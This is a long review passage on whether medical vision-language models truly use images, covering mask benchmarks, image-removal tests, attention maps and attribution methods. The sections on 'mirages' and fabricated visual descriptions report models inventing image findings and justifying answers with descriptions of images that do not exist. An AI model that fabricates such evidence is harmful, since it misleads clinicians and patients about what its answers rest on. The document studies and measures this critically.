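Dice averages usually cover only images that contain the target, so they can hide a model's tendency to outline structures that are absent. *Benchmarking Foundation and Large Language Models for Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often models return an empty mask when the target is absent. Without task-specific examples, MedSAM3 had the highest average Dice, 0.61, compared with 0.32 for the medical model MedPLIB, 0.17 for Text4Seg and 0.13 for LISA. But MedSAM3 left the mask empty for only about 3% of the images without a target. On breast images its Dice was 0.77, and it drew a mass in every image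 that had none. MedPLIB never returned an empty mask, while Text4Seg did so in 56% of cases despite its poor outlines. Most of these models outline absent structures, as GPT-4o did when it painted nuclei in platelets, so a mask is weak evidence that the structure exists, let alone that it led to the diagnosis.

Some test prompts may also help the model too much. In certain benchmarks, researchers write the text prompt from the expert's mask, so the wording may reveal the target's size. A doctor with a new image has no expert mask to write a prompt from. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) examines this problem.

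### From "it outlines the nucleus" to "it used the nucleus"

Suppose that a model classifies a cell as an eosinophil and also outlines its nucleus accurately. To conclude that the nucleus led to the classification, one needs four premises:

1. The outline fits the nucleus.
2. An outline that fits shows that the vision-language model itself located the nucleus.
3. If the model could locate the nucleus for the outline, the same information was available when it classified the cell.
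4. If the information was available, the classification depended on it.

Dice scores test whether the outline fits. For a large, clearly stained nucleus it often does.

Whether the vision-language model located the nucleus is harder to establish, because the user's request already contains the word "nucleus". In the special-token design, the language model could pass on little more than that word, and SAM2 could then find a matching shape with its own encoder. A result from Cao and colleagues fits this possibility. They grouped the special token's vectors from many images by target, then used the Davies–Bouldin index to compare the spread within groups with the distance between them. The index fell from 3.75 to 1.75 over training, which means that vectors for the same target became more alike relative to those for other targets. This would be expected if the vectors mainly carried the target's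 name. However, vectors in a tight group can still contain some information about position, so the result does not prove that SAM2 does all the locating.

In the last stage of training, Cao and colleagues froze the whole vision-language model and trained only the SAM2 part on more masks. This improved the outlines but could not change the model's diagnoses, because the weights that produce them stayed the same. The Dice score can therefore rise without any change in how the model reaches its answers.

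In their second training stage, Yang and colleagues froze MedPixel's segmentation part and trained its language model to prefer replies that led to better masks. Dice on unnamed targets rose from 0.63 to 0.67, so the language model's choice of target affects the outline. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether MedPixel's written reasoning identified the right structure. After this training, the average Dice was 0.87 when the reasoning was correct and 0.42 when it was not. Correct reasoning and accurate masks usually go together, but a mean of 0.42 implies that some masks covered much of the right structure even though the reasoning did not identify it correctly.

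The assumption that the same information was available during classification is best supported when both tasks use the same image encoder. *NuJEV* (2026) describes such a model for tissue slides. A small add-on network predicts the centre and type of each nucleus from the output of the encoder that also supplies the language model. But the add-on uses a 32 × 32 grid of features from before a merging step, while the language model receives the merged features. Merging may blur details that the add-on can still use, so even a shared encoder does not guarantee that the language model receives all the information available to the add-on.

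Training can also deliberately separate outlining from question answering. Outlining requires fine spatial detail, whereas answering a medical question benefits from more abstract information, and Cao and colleagues found that training for both at once caused interference. They therefore multiplied the segmentation training signal reaching the language model by 0.01 during joint training. The outlines could still improve, but the language model, which writes the diagnosis, learned only a little from the segmentation task.

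Some evidence suggests that learning to locate structures helps models with other tasks. Luo and colleagues found that VividMed answered questions and wrote reports better when its training included visual grounding, which means marking the structures and findings named in the text. This suggests that locating structures and producing text can draw on the same knowledge. However, the improvement is an average across many images and does not show which region any particular answer was based on.

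The premise that available information must have influenced the classification fails even if everything before it holds. Consider a network with one encoder and two outputs, one for the class and one for the mask. Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026) trained nine networks of this kind on brain tumours in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*. The training minimises a sum of two errors:

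total error = classification error + λ × (1 − Dice)

The number λ sets how much the mask counts. Nothing in this sum requires the two outputs to use the same features. Applied to blood cells, the encoder might compute one number, n, for the shape of the nucleus and another, g, for the colour of the granules. The score for "eosinophil" could then be

score = a × n + b × g

Neutrophils and eosinophils both have lobed nuclei, so training might set the value of *a* close to zero, leaving the classifier to rely on granule colour. The mask output would still use information about the nucleus and could trace it perfectly. Changing the nucleus would then alter the mask but not the classification.

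An accurate outline is still useful to a doctor, who can use it to measure a tumour or to check that a structure the model labels as a nucleus is one. If the vision-language model itself wrote the location, an accurate outline also makes it less likely that the model got a diagnosis wrong because it couldn't find the structure.

### Masks offered as explanations

Some researchers present a mask as the reason for a diagnosis. In *Medical Imaging Fusing Vision Transformer*, Wang and Mainardi (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish benign from malignant lesions of the larynx in endoscopic images. The classifier is a Swin Transformer, which takes only images and outputs a class, so it is not a vision-language model. Its accuracy was 82% on 1,709 test images. They ran MedSAM separately on the same image and offered its mask as the explanation of the classifier's prediction.

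Wang and Mainardi argue that segmentation can highlight the regions that doctors examine in practice, which makes the result easier for them to understand. They also argue that MedSAM and the classifier have the "same transformer backbone", so the mask is a natural and consistent explanation of the decision.

The appeal to doctors' habits supports the plausibility of the masks, but not their faithfulness. The argument about the backbone depends on both outputs coming from one shared network. In the published diagram, the image goes separately into the Swin Transformer and MedSAM, with no connection between them. "The same backbone" can therefore only mean that both networks are transformers, and two transformers with different weights can rely on quite different parts of an image.

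MedSAM's mask therefore cannot depend on what the classifier decided or how it reached that decision. The classifier labelled 661 of the test images malignant, but 210 of those showed benign lesions. A neat outline around the lesion would look just as convincing in these false positives as in the correct cases. Wang and Mainardi show one example, in which the mask covers most of a malignant lesion, but report no Dice score. They also do not state how the lesion's location was indicated to MedSAM, which normally needs a box or a point.

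Written explanations that accompany a mask can have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues trained MedPixel to describe the structures it outlines, using almost 10,000 explanations that a program assembled from templates. The program measured the expert's mask and turned the numbers into words. For example, it called a region "large" if it covered between 20% and 45% of the image, and "oval" if it was moderately longer than it was wide. It used other measurements to describe the location, brightness and border sharpness, then added general medical knowledge, such as the liver's blood supply.

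A model trained on such text learns to describe the expert region in the language of a careful radiologist. The description may well be accurate, and it is useful to a doctor who wants to know what the mask contains. But the program that wrote the training examples had no access to any model's decision, so the examples could not teach MedPixel to report what its own diagnosis depended on.

Although their networks had been trained to output tumour masks directly, Nguezet and colleagues explained the classification with masks made from the highest-scoring areas of attribution maps, which score parts of the image by their supposed importance to the classification. They accept that a dedicated segmenter may trace the tumour more accurately, but argue that a mask made from the classifier's own attribution map preserves a link to its decision. If the classifier relied on the edge of the skull,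 for instance, a faithful mask would include that edge and could have a poor Dice score as a result.

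## Whether the answer depends on the image at all

Researchers can draw a mask or an attribution map for any answer, including one that the model would have given without the image. If a vision-language model calls every chest X-ray normal, its answer doesn't depend on any region of the image, so a heatmap over the lungs can't explain it. It therefore makes sense to test image dependence, or how much removing or replacing the image changes the answers, before looking for the regions that affect them.

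The conclusion is safe for a model whose answers never change, but weaker for a single answer, because a model might recognise an effusion in the image and also say "yes" by default when there is no image. The model's probabilities can also change without changing the answer. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-27B yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, with the radiologist's report in the prompt, and then swapped the X-ray for another. Only 4.7% of the answers changed, but in 32.2% of the trials the odds of "yes" against "no" shifted by a factor of more than 1.6. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) made medical images gradually noisier or blurrier, and caution that a model that keeps answering has not necessarily stopped using the image.

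### Removing and replacing the image

In all these tests the question stays the same and only the image changes.

| Condition | Procedure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | Send the question alone | Which questions the model can answer from text | The model may refuse or fall back on a default answer |
| Blank image | Send a plain grey, white or black picture | The same, with the usual input format | The model may notice that the picture is empty |
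| Shuffled pixels | Cut the image into squares and rearrange them | Whether the answer needs the layout of the image | Colour and texture survive, and may be enough |
| Another patient's image | Swap in a real image of the same kind | Whether the answer follows this patient's image | The same answer may be correct for both patients |
| Similar image, different answer | Swap in a close match with a different correct answer | Whether the model picks up the detail that decides the answer | The two images may differ in other ways too |

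A fall in accuracy without the image is easy to misread because it depends on how the model responds when the image is missing. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. When asked whether a finding was present, three models that normally used the X-ray then said "no" every time they gave an answer. On a test set where 70% of the correct answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" would score 70% without any medical image.

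Swapping in another patient's X-ray avoids this problem. For each question that a model had answered correctly, Lotfinia and colleagues tried one X-ray with the same correct answer and one with the opposite answer. Gemma-4-26B changed 22% of its answers when the correct answer stayed the same and 54% when it reversed, so its answers depended partly on the finding. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 14% and 15%, so its answers depended on the image but not on the finding. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, so none of its answers changed. The gap between the two rates is about 31 points for Gemma, 1 for Mistral and 0 for LLaVA-Med. A model that ignores the image always gets 0 on this measure, whatever mix of questions the test contains.

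### Splitting an accuracy score

Suppose that a model answers the same 100 questions with and without their images:

| | Correct without image | Wrong without image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with image | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Wrong with image | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The model needed the image for 24 of its 60 correct answers and got the other 36 right without it. Removing the image lowers accuracy by only 18 points because the model then correctly answers six questions it got wrong with the image (24 − 6 = 18). If each question has four options, guessing would get about 25 right, so perhaps 17 of the 42 correct answers without an image reflect medical knowledge or clues in the wording.

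### Mirages

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, studied what models write when the image is missing. They call an answer a "mirage" if it describes the non-existent image without expressing doubt. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, all without images. One question, for example, is what type of fracture an X-ray shows. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and the researchers counted responses that did neither as mirages.

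All the frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages (descriptions of images that did not exist) more than 60% of the time on average. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a non-existent chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro described a stroke in a non-existent brain scan.

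Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses 200 times per type of image, using a prompt that falsely stated that an image was attached. The model reported diseases far more often than normal results. This test shows what could happen if an upload failed unnoticed, but it doesn't measure how often the model would invent a disease when nothing suggested that there was an image.

Four frontier models also kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average when tested on six standard benchmarks without the images. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 61.5% with them. Its accuracy without images fell on this and two other benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if it had an image,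 but they did not examine its internal workings.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, without the X-rays. It ranked first on the benchmark's held-out test, ahead of every frontier model and more than 10% above the radiologists' average. ReXVQA's questions must therefore contain strong clues to their answers. The result doesn't show that the frontier models rely on the same clues, because this model was trained on the benchmark's own questions.

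### Fabricated visual descriptions

Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, gave four models 60 questions from an Italian medical exam, all chosen because they seemed to require the image. When a blank picture replaced the image, accuracy fell by 2.4 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash (from 83.7% to 81.3%), 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5 for GPT-5-mini and 27.9 for GPT-4o (from 83.2% to 55.3%).

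Felizzi and colleagues take GPT-4o's large drop as the strongest sign of visual grounding, but also report that it came mostly from refusals to answer. Although a refusal shows that the model detected the missing image, it gives little evidence of how much the model uses an image when there is one.

The models often invented the reasons they wrote for their answers. When a blank picture replaced a chest X-ray showing ECG electrodes, GPT-5-mini described regularly spaced objects over the chest and chose the correct answer. When a brain scan was missing, Gemini 2.0 described a bright signal from contrast dye and chose a wrong answer. The models seemed to pick an answer and then describe an image that would justify it.

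In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tried to measure how often this happens with three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Between 68% and 74% of responses made a visual claim that was not in the question. In 38–43% of responses, the model made such a claim and gave the same answer when it received a different image. These figures may overstate the problem, because "yes" can be the correct answer for both images. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* gives a clearer example. A model received a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal CT scan, wrote that the X-ray was unsuitable for judging the liver, and then called the liver normal.

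Models also invent findings when they have the right image. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) had radiologists check 2,520 readings of real scans by seven models from late 2024 and early 2025. The radiologists judged that 74.4% of the readings contained fabricated findings. When Gemini 2.0 also received the patient's clinical details, the findings it described fitted its diagnosis in 96% of cases, yet 43% of its readings contained a fabricated finding or misidentified the type of scan or body part.

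### Why training allows this, and attempts to change it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models learn. Training minimises the average surprise at the correct answer A, given the question Q and the image V. The best model that ignores the image is worse than the best model that uses it by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

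H is uncertainty, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. If half the answers to a yes-or-no question are "yes", the image can add at most 1 bit. If 90% are "yes", it can add at most 0.47 bits, so a model loses less by ignoring it. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to respond to them.

Ahmed and colleagues added training cases with blank or wrong images and a target response that declines to answer. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the mirage rate on these questions fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. The trained models were also sometimes too cautious. In four runs, one model declined 3.5–25% of questions with valid images.

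*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, July 2026) instead rewarded a model for changing its answer when the image changed. The study defines five main conditions (the real image, a blank one, a shuffled one, no image and a "hard negative") and a sixth that adds noise, blur or other damage to the image. The hard negative is the most similar image with a different recorded answer, chosen using CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors. During training, the model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for giving a different answer to the hard negative. A correct answer therefore earned 1.5 points if the model's answer changed with the image and 1 if it did not.

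The search compares the answers recorded for two images, but those answers may be to different questions. For example, one scan could be labelled "yes" for an enlarged liver and another "no" for a fracture, although both livers are enlarged. The model would then get the extra half point for changing an answer that should stay the same. Some pairs have a similarity of 1.00, so the two images may even be identical.

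The table compares the resulting model, CORAL, with the model it started from and two models that other researchers trained only to give correct answers. The scores are averages over four medical benchmarks with 100 questions each.

| Model | Correct with image | Correct with blank image | Correct with no image | Same answer after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
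| Trained on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 50.8% | 69.8% |

CORAL is the most accurate. It is also less often wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one (6%, down from 14%). But it keeps its answer after shuffling more often than the original model does, a result Zafar and colleagues acknowledge as unfavourable. Its accuracy without an image rose by 16 points, more than twice the gain with the image. The gap between real and blank images hardly changed (13.0 points before, 12.3 after). Part of the improvement may come from learning patterns in the questions, since three of the four benchmarks also supplied training data.

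The meaning of "shuffling" in these results is uncertain. The July paper describes it as rearranging squares of 32 × 32 pixels. *Beyond Accuracy* gives matching figures for the first three models but describes the test as replacing the image with another from the same benchmark.

### A blind model or a weak benchmark

A high score without images may mean that the questions are too easy to answer from text. One of the Italian exam questions described a skin lesion's size, colour, edges and rough texture, and GPT-4o diagnosed it correctly without the photograph, as a doctor might have. Pathology benchmarks have this problem too. A model in *PathoJev* (2026) scored 86.2% on one benchmark without images and 95.1% with images.

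How much accuracy a model loses when images are removed depends on the benchmark as well as the model. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from questions based on two medical journals. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 29.6 points on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions but by only 1 point on the *JAMA* questions.

Choosing better questions makes it harder for models to answer without the image, but does not prevent it. Clinicians agreed that 175 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions required the image, yet GPT-5 answered 37.7% of them correctly without it, when guessing would give 20%. Its score fell to 20% when Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, so the original options had probably given it clues. With the images, GPT-5 scored 66.3%, so it used them for at least some questions.

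Asadi and colleagues suggest deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The score can fall below the 20% expected from guessing among five options because the remaining questions are all ones that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, and it would tend to repeat the same wrong answer where the image made no difference. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using these scores only to compare the models that were used to filter the questions.

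Image dependence also varies with the rest of the prompt. When Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues swapped the X-rays and asked for a plain yes or no, MedGemma-27B changed 20.9% of its answers without the radiologist's report but 4.3% with it. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made almost no difference. If a hospital supplies earlier reports with each scan, the answers could therefore depend much less on the image than a test without reports would suggest.

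Showing that a model's answer clearly depends on the image does not show which region mattered. Two patients' X-rays can differ in the finding that the question asks about, but also in medical devices, other diseases and how the X-ray was taken. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48% of its correct answers when it received an X-ray with the opposite finding. On questions where a radiologist had marked the finding, blacking out the marked area changed only 17.5% of its correct answers.

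## Where attention falls while the model answers

Covering parts of an image one at a time requires running the model again for each part. Attention maps need much less extra computation because the decoder already computes the weights. Liu and colleagues chose them partly for this reason in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, which tests medical vision-language models on about 28,000 questions. But turning the weights into a map involves several choices, and a map can match the region an expert marked without showing what the answer depended on.

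### From attention weights to a map

To get a single map, researchers have to choose a token, and either a layer or a way of averaging. Liu and colleagues used the last token of the question. They also tried all the question's tokens and the whole input. In the two models they compared, the last token's map matched the expert regions at least as well as the alternatives.

Some patches receive a lot of attention whatever the question. To reduce their effect, Liu and colleagues normalise each map by a second one, obtained with the prompt "Write a general description of the image." One simple way to do this is to divide the first map by the second. Suppose a patch in the corner has a weight of 0.020 under both prompts, while a patch over the liver has 0.010 when the question is about the liver and 0.002 under the general prompt. The corner patch is brighter on the raw map, but after division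 it scores 1 and the liver patch scores 5.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, used attention from different tokens. They told each model to look at a tissue image and locate a structure, then took the attention from the tokens that named it. They averaged this attention over heads and over the middle third of the layers. If the name had several tokens, they kept the highest value at each patch. They then smoothed the map, enlarged it to the size of the image, and kept the brightest 20% of pixels as a mask.

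The choice of layers makes a large difference. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured a mean IoU with the expert boxes of 18.8% using the middle third of the layers, 11.9% using the last third and 7.2% using the first. They preferred the middle layers because earlier work had found the strongest signal from the correct region there. Liu and colleagues illustrate their results with the layer that best fits the expert regions. Both choices make sense for testing whether a model registers a structure's location, but the layer that best matches the expert regions may not be the one that determines the answer.

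### Methods that combine layers or use gradients

Other attribution maps are meant to account for what happens to the information after a single attention step. Most use gradients, which measure how fast the score for an answer changes when one number in the network or the image changes slightly.

| Method | Calculation | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Average each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which stands for information that bypasses attention, then multiply the results across layers | Ignores the value vectors and which answer the model is scoring |
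| Gradient-weighted attention | Multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the answer's score, and keep the positive products | Reflects only small changes in the weights |
| Grad-CAM | Weight each channel of a late feature grid by its average gradient, add the channels up, and keep the positive values | The grid is coarse |
| Integrated gradients | Average the gradient over steps from a baseline picture to the real one, then multiply by the difference between the two pictures | Slow, and depends on the baseline |

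*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* explains that Grad-CAM became popular for chest X-ray classifiers because it works without altering or retraining the network. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* lists integrated gradients, which needs many passes through the network, among the methods that take substantially longer than a single gradient calculation.

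The extra passes help when a model is already almost certain, for example that an X-ray shows an effusion. Making the effusion slightly brighter or darker then hardly changes the score, so the gradient there is close to zero, even though the effusion may have produced the high score. Integrated gradients moves in steps from a baseline, such as a black picture, to the real picture, and so includes the steps at which the score rose. Its values add up to the difference in score between the real picture and the baseline.

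### Scoring a map against an expert region

Suppose an attention map covers a grid of 16 × 16 patches, and the expert box contains 16 of the 256 patches, or 6.25% of the image. A quarter of the attention is spread evenly inside the box and the rest evenly outside it. Each patch in the box is then five times as bright as a patch outside it.

| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
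| Attribution mass in mask | Share of the map's total that lies in the expert region | 0.25 |
| Attention ratio | That share ÷ the region's share of the image | 0.25 ÷ 0.0625 = 4 |
| KL divergence from the expert region | Σ (1/m) × ln[(1/m) ÷ aⱼ], over the m patches in the region | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| Pointing game | A hit if the brightest point lies in the region | Hit |
| Effective support | exp(H) ÷ N, where H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ over all N patches | 214 ÷ 256 = 0.84 |

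Here aⱼ is patch j's share of the attention. An even map has an attention ratio of 1. The KL divergence is 0 when attention is spread evenly over the expert region with none outside it, and it grows as the match gets worse. Liu and colleagues added the KL divergence because the attention ratio ignores how attention is distributed within the box. They also use the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric version with an upper limit.

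Effective support is the number of equally bright patches that would have the same entropy as the map, divided by the total number of patches in the image. It doesn't use the expert region. It is 1 for an even map and 1/256 if a single patch receives all the attention. In the example it is 0.84, so a map with a clear bright spot can still score close to 1.

### Heatmaps and radiologists

Researchers compared heatmaps with regions marked by experts for image classifiers before they did so for medical vision-language models. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, on several network designs and set a human benchmark for the same task. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* says the X-rays showed ten common conditions, including lung lesions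 and pleural effusions. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods did worse than the radiologists.

Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes. It located findings better when the classifier was more confident. Its low resolution probably explains part of the gap, since a feature grid of about 10 × 10 cells cannot trace the thin rim of air in a small pneumothorax.

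Heatmaps can score much higher on other tasks. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' masks on 912 CT images, and a pointing-game score of 0.91. The few lesions the maps missed were typically smaller than 3 mm or had low contrast. Later work has reused the chest X-ray study's expert masks, known as CheXlocalize. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, scores its maps against them by hit rate and mean IoU.

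Like other overlap scores, these do not test whether a map is faithful to what the model used. If a heatmap for a pneumothorax highlights only a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air, its overlap with the region marked by experts is zero whether or not the classifier relied on the tube.

The radiologists' marks show where the disease is, so comparing a heatmap with them can show whether it would help a doctor find the disease. The study by Saporta and colleagues is good evidence that heatmaps at the time were poor at this. It does not establish how much of the error came from the heatmap methods and how much from classifiers that used other parts of the image.

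### Medical images and everyday photographs

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on eight medical vision-language models. The questions in their test set, VGMED, name the structure and are meant to separate finding a structure from knowing which one matters. They converted masks from more than 40 public segmentation datasets to boxes, which gave 13,962 image-box pairs. Each pair has a localisation question, such as whether the image contains a liver, and an attribute question, such as whether the kidney is enlarged. GPT-4 wrote the attribute questions. Three doctors checked that the questions were clinically relevant, referred to the box and required little medical reasoning.

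For comparison, the researchers drew the same number of samples from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, and generated questions about them in a similar way. The medical models included LLaVA-Med, two sizes of HuatuoGPT-Vision and two of VILA-M3.

All eight models' attention maps matched the expert boxes less well on medical images than on photographs. This held for the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5, the newer InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and a version of HuatuoGPT-Vision with an image encoder trained on biomedical pictures. In most layers, the attention ratio was lower and both divergences were higher for both kinds of question. Liu and colleagues conclude that the failure is specific to medical images, and they propose a correction to the attention weights called VGRefine. They plot the comparison as curves across layers instead of giving a table,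 so the exact size of the gap is hard to state.

The comparison is convincing evidence of a difference between the two sets of images, but the cause may not be that one set is medical. Photographs in COCO often show distinct objects with clear edges, whereas a liver lesion on a CT scan may be a slightly darker patch of grey. Liu and colleagues do not report matching the two sets for the size of the boxed object or its contrast with the background.

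Box size affects the measures even if the question has no effect on the model's attention. An even map has a KL divergence of ln 5 = 1.6 from a box that covers 20% of the image, but ln 50 = 3.9 from a box that covers 2%. If the medical structures are smaller on average, part of the difference in KL divergence therefore comes from box size alone. Smaller boxes alone would not lower the attention ratio, because an even map scores 1 for a box of any size, and the highest possible score rises from 5 for the larger box to 50 for the smaller one. Smaller boxes could lower the ratio if models concentrate attention poorly on small or faint targets, which would fit the Grad-CAM results on small findings. In that case, the same problem would occur with small or faint objects in ordinary photographs.

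The models may have seen some of the test photographs during training, which could also matter. Much of LLaVA's training data consists of questions about COCO images, and HuatuoGPT-Vision's training included LLaVA's data.

One could test these explanations by pairing each medical image with a photograph whose object has the same size and contrast, preferably from a collection the models had not seen. A simpler test would compare large organs with small lesions within VGMED. If maps of the liver were also much worse than maps of equally large objects in photographs, size could not be the reason.

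### Pathology models and PathBind

Zhang and colleagues combined attention maps with the no-image test from the previous section. Across five pathology benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro answered an average of 53.5% of questions correctly without images and 76.0% with them. Random choice scored 32.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 46.9% without images and 68.1% with them.

The researchers then built a harder benchmark, PathBind. It has 1,500 questions selected from the existing benchmarks, 600 new ones from a private teaching atlas and 500 regions that experts marked with boxes. To select the 1,500, they removed every question that both GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro had answered correctly without the image, and then those that at least three of five other models could answer. Pathologists reviewed the remaining questions.

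The filter did not remove all the clues. Gemini-3-Pro still answered 54.2% of the PathBind questions correctly without images, when guessing would give 25%. Some text-only answers also seem to change from run to run. If none of the 1,500 filtered questions could be answered by both models without the image, their scores would add up to at most 100%, but they add up to about 105%.

The most striking comparison is between Patho-R1, a pathology model, and Qwen2.5-VL, the general-purpose model it is built on. PathMMU is one of the older benchmarks, and the last two rows come from the larger of PathBind's two sets of expert boxes.

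| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Patho-R1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PathMMU, correct with image | 51.6% | 63.1% |
| PathMMU, correct without image | 30.5% | 47.8% |
| PathBind, correct with image | 53.8% | 63.6% |
| PathBind, correct without image | 35.2% | 45.6% |
| IoU of attention mask with expert box | 23.3% | 17.4% |
| Recall of expert box | 71.6% | 55.9% |

On PathMMU, adding the image raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 21.1 points but Patho-R1's by only 15.3. Zhang and colleagues call this the "domain training illusion", in which training on pathology improves the answers without a matching improvement in how the model uses the image. Patho-R1 still scored 44–48% on PathMMU when a blank or unrelated picture replaced the correct one.

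The smaller gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because Patho-R1 had less room to improve. It answered 52.2% of the PathMMU questions wrongly without the image, and adding the image reduced its errors by 29%, compared with 30% for Qwen2.5-VL. On PathBind, the image added almost the same number of points for both models (18.0 and 18.6), which is a larger share of Patho-R1's errors. These figures don't suggest that pathology training made Patho-R1 use images less.

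The decline in its attention scores is harder to dismiss, and the scores of Quilt-LLaVA, another pathology model, also fell. But PathGen-LLaVA and HuatuoGPT-Vision scored slightly higher than the general-purpose models Zhang and colleagues paired them with. So the effect of medical training on attention varies between models.

The absolute IoU scores understate how well the maps locate the relevant region, because the attention mask always covers 20% of the image while the median expert box covers 4.8%. Even a mask that contained the whole of such a box would have an IoU of only 0.24. Recall, the share of the box that the mask covers, is more informative here. A randomly placed mask would cover about 20% of the box on average, whereas Qwen2.5-VL's covered 71.6%. Its attention was clearly concentrated on the right area, but also on much of the surrounding tissue.

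Effective support was above 90% for every model tested, which Zhang and colleagues describe as close to uniform attention. In their appendix, they explain that attention naturally spreads over similar-looking patches, so they do not treat a high value alone as a failure of grounding. The 16 × 16 example supports this caution, because effective support would still be 94% if the patches in the box were three times as bright as the others.

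Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the maps change with the structure requested. For each image, they made one map for the structure in the expert box and two for structures named in other samples, then calculated the correlations between the three maps. The correlations were high for most models, so asking for a different structure often left the map much the same. This is a concern for anyone who uses such a map to explain a particular answer.

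However, the procedure may account for part of the similarity between the maps. The two substitute structures may not be present in the image, which would leave the attention no correct place to move. Smoothing also makes maps more alike, and the researchers did not normalise by a generic prompt, so patches that are bright for every prompt raise the correlation. A stricter test would prompt the model for two structures that experts have marked in different parts of the same image.

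These maps also come from an instruction to locate a named structure, so the model may attend to other tissue when asked for a diagnosis.

### Does attention explain a prediction?

Researchers have argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions since at least 2019, when Jain and Wallace tested networks that process text (*Attention is not Explanation*). They reasoned that if it does, the attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

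Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation with leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of deleting each word, was about 0.30. In one negative review, the network gave most of its attention to the word "waste", but another set of weights, concentrated on "was", produced the same prediction.

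They suspect that attention correlated weakly with gradients because their main network mixed information between words. It read each text in both directions, so the vector at one word could carry information from all the others. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65. Vision-language models mix information between image patches in a similar way.

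The exceptions included recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where changing the attention weights changed many positive predictions. Jain and Wallace think that a few highly informative words decide these cases. By analogy, an attention map might be more reliable for a finding with one unmistakable sign than for a diagnosis that depends on many faint ones.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights by hand, separately for each text. A trained network computes these weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so it might never produce the altered ones. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second one does not refute the first.

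They proposed several tests of their own. One replaces the learned weights with equal ones. For sorting news articles by topic, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the attention weights could hardly explain the network's success. For diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained a second network to make the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. It succeeded, but its weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found by hand.

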